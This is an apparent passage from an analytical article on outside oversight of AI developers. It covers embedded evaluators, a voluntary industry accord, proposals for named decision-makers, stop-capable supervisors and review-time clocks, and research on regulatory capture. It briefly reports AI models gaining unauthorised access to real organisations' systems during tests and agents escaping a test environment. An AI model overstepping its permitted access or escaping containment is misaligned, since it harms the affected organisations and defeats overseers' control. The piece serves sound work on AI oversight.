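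Evaluators with access to several companies could also recognise a problem that appears in more than one of them. OpenAI's disclosure of the breach led Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. Anthropic found three incidents it had missed, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

Anthropic cited bank supervision as a model, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that its plan leaves out three features that make bank supervisors effective. A bank cannot stop paying a supervisor it dislikes. The supervisor follows a known series of steps, from a question to a warning to an order. At the end of those steps it can act, for instance by freezing a product. Without these features, evaluators depend on the company to listen to them. They may also come to share the company's outlook after months in its office,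 especially if they hope to work there.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both taken early steps. Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators in its October share filing, and OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. The contract terms will matter more than whether evaluators have desks or passes at the company. A useful contract would let evaluators publish serious concerns without the company's approval and bar the company from ending their access because of what they found.

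On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord is voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". His appointment may increase political pressure on the companies, but the accord does not legally bind them.

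The board committee would add little at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had one. At Meta and xAI it would be new, but each company's founder could replace its members. An external auditor could help more there, provided the founder did not also choose the auditor. Illinois lets developers meet some of its requirements by following equivalent federal rules, but only if those rules require independent audits of similar strength, so a voluntary promise would not qualify.

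### A name, a stop and two clocks

*Who Can Say No?* goes further than the promises made in September. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time, with consequences if they fail. They ask developers to say who can do this inside and outside the company, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. Each answer should include a named person, a date, a number others can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested, and a company that has never stopped anything should say so.

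The first proposal is that every consequential decision be recorded in writing before anyone acts on it. The record would state who made the decision, who supplied the evidence, who objected and whether the company could still reverse it. A public summary would name the decision-maker but keep the objectors' names confidential. In its posts about last summer's pauses, OpenAI wrote only that "we" decided, and such a record would show whether "we" meant an executive or the safety committee.

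Naming the person responsible for a decision makes it harder for a captured board to avoid blame by calling the decision collective, but it does not prevent the decision. The person named may be a scapegoat for a choice the founder made. Executives who fear blame may also avoid decisions that are sensible but hard to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues would reduce that fear by judging how someone reached a decision instead of how it turned out. Reviewers would need the full record to do this fairly.

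The second proposal is a supervisor inside each developer who can stop certain actions. These include starting a training run that uses more than a set amount of computing, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting autonomous agents work outside their restricted environment. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive. All participating developers would pay into a common fund run by an independent body. A concern would go first to a senior person at the company, then to the board, and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each stage.

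The common fund resembles the one in Gujarat, although Rosenbacke and colleagues do not propose assigning supervisors at random. The list of actions is also broader than that of OpenAI's committee, which has explicit power to halt only releases. A supervisor could have ordered the July test to stop once the agents' escape became known. But to act on the June alert, the supervisor would have had to see it directly or hear about it from someone.

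The main weakness of this proposal is that it needs the company's consent. A captured board has little reason to sign such a contract, and a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work elsewhere. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that lasting supervision will require a law. They note that American banks once supervised each other by agreement. Before the country had a central bank, the New York clearing house examined its member banks, published what it found, and expelled those that failed. Banks had a strong reason to stay, and AI developers would need a similar one. Customers, insurers or suppliers of computing could provide it by refusing to deal with companies that left.

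The third proposal is to publish two figures for each new generation of model: the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release, and the time an independent team needs to complete a review defined in advance. Suppose a developer builds a new generation every four months and one team needs six months to review each. After a year the developer has built three generations but the team has finished reviewing only the first, so decisions about the third rest on checks of a model two generations older. Developers would also state in advance which checks they must finish before taking the next step.

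These figures would show a growing backlog, but they don't measure the quality of the checks. A developer could record a project's start later than it really began, or narrow the review to shorten it. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect such manipulation and want the supervisor to keep both clocks. They also cite the Hugging Face breach, where engineers saw some of the suspicious traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until July. A company could measure that delay after every serious incident, and directors could ask whether it was getting longer.

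Nobody has tested these three measures together. The paper supports them with 50 older examples, from football referees to the two keys needed to launch a nuclear missile, but presents these as illustrations of its principles, not proof that they would work for AI. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. Its most practical suggestion is that a company can publish the names, figures and rules without slowing down or waiting for its rivals. Refusing to do even this would give outsiders some reason to doubt the company's oversight.

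### Who captures the checkers

Moving power to an outside body may only give the company another body to capture. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in January and February 2024 and asked which of 15 mechanisms the industry used to influence American policymakers. They grouped the mechanisms into five types. The last column of the table shows how each type applies to the bodies discussed here.

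| Type | Mechanisms | How it could affect a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Advocacy; procedural obstruction | Companies press for narrow audits or delay the standards auditors use |
| Incentives | Donations and gifts; private threats; revolving door | An evaluator goes easy on a possible future employer |
| Information | Agenda-setting; information management; information overload | The developer decides which tests count, withholds logs or sends too many |
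| Culture | Group identity; relationship networks; status | Evaluators adopt the outlook of engineers they admire |
| Indirect influence | Capture of academics, media and private regulators; public relations | Researchers who depend on company funding or computing avoid criticism |

Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10 and information management in 9. The interviewees worried more about regulation that was too weak or missing than about rules designed to keep out competitors. Several said that companies steered discussions towards technical details, where officials had to rely on the industry's figures. The same could happen to an auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its framework, and not whether the framework is any good.

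One interviewee was particularly concerned about private auditors, saying that they attend the same events as the companies they may have to assess, which makes cultural capture easier. Most interviewees thought that transparency rules alone would not do enough to curb industry influence, and many doubted that specific measures could prevent cultural capture. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding and more technical expertise in government, so that officials depend less on the industry for both.

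Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not believe that the industry had already captured American AI policy. Their views predate all three state laws, and the sample was not random and included no one then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Illinois governor JB Pritzker took a harsher view when he signed SB 315, saying that many in Washington "are captive to special interests" that profit from a lack of regulation, according to the Daily Herald. He was promoting his own law, and a politician may oppose regulation for reasons other than capture.

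Even an independent body may fail to use its powers fully. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. The American aviation regulator let Boeing check much of the 737 MAX itself. An outside body that relies on an AI developer's staff and data could make either mistake without anyone bribing or threatening it.

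The results from Gujarat are the best evidence that outside checks can be useful despite the risk that companies will capture them. Capture there depended heavily on the auditors' terms of work, which a regulator can change. Colleges that did not compete with the auditors for clients also re-checked their work.

An outside checker helps most when the people who can influence it are not the people who can influence the board. Suppose the board and the checker each have a 30% chance of being captured. If those chances are independent, the chance that both are captured is only 9% (0.3²). If the company chooses, pays and informs both, that chance could be as high as 30%, and the outside check would add almost nothing. An auditor assigned by the state and paid from a common fund would still need the developer's data, but would have less reason to interpret it in the developer's favour.
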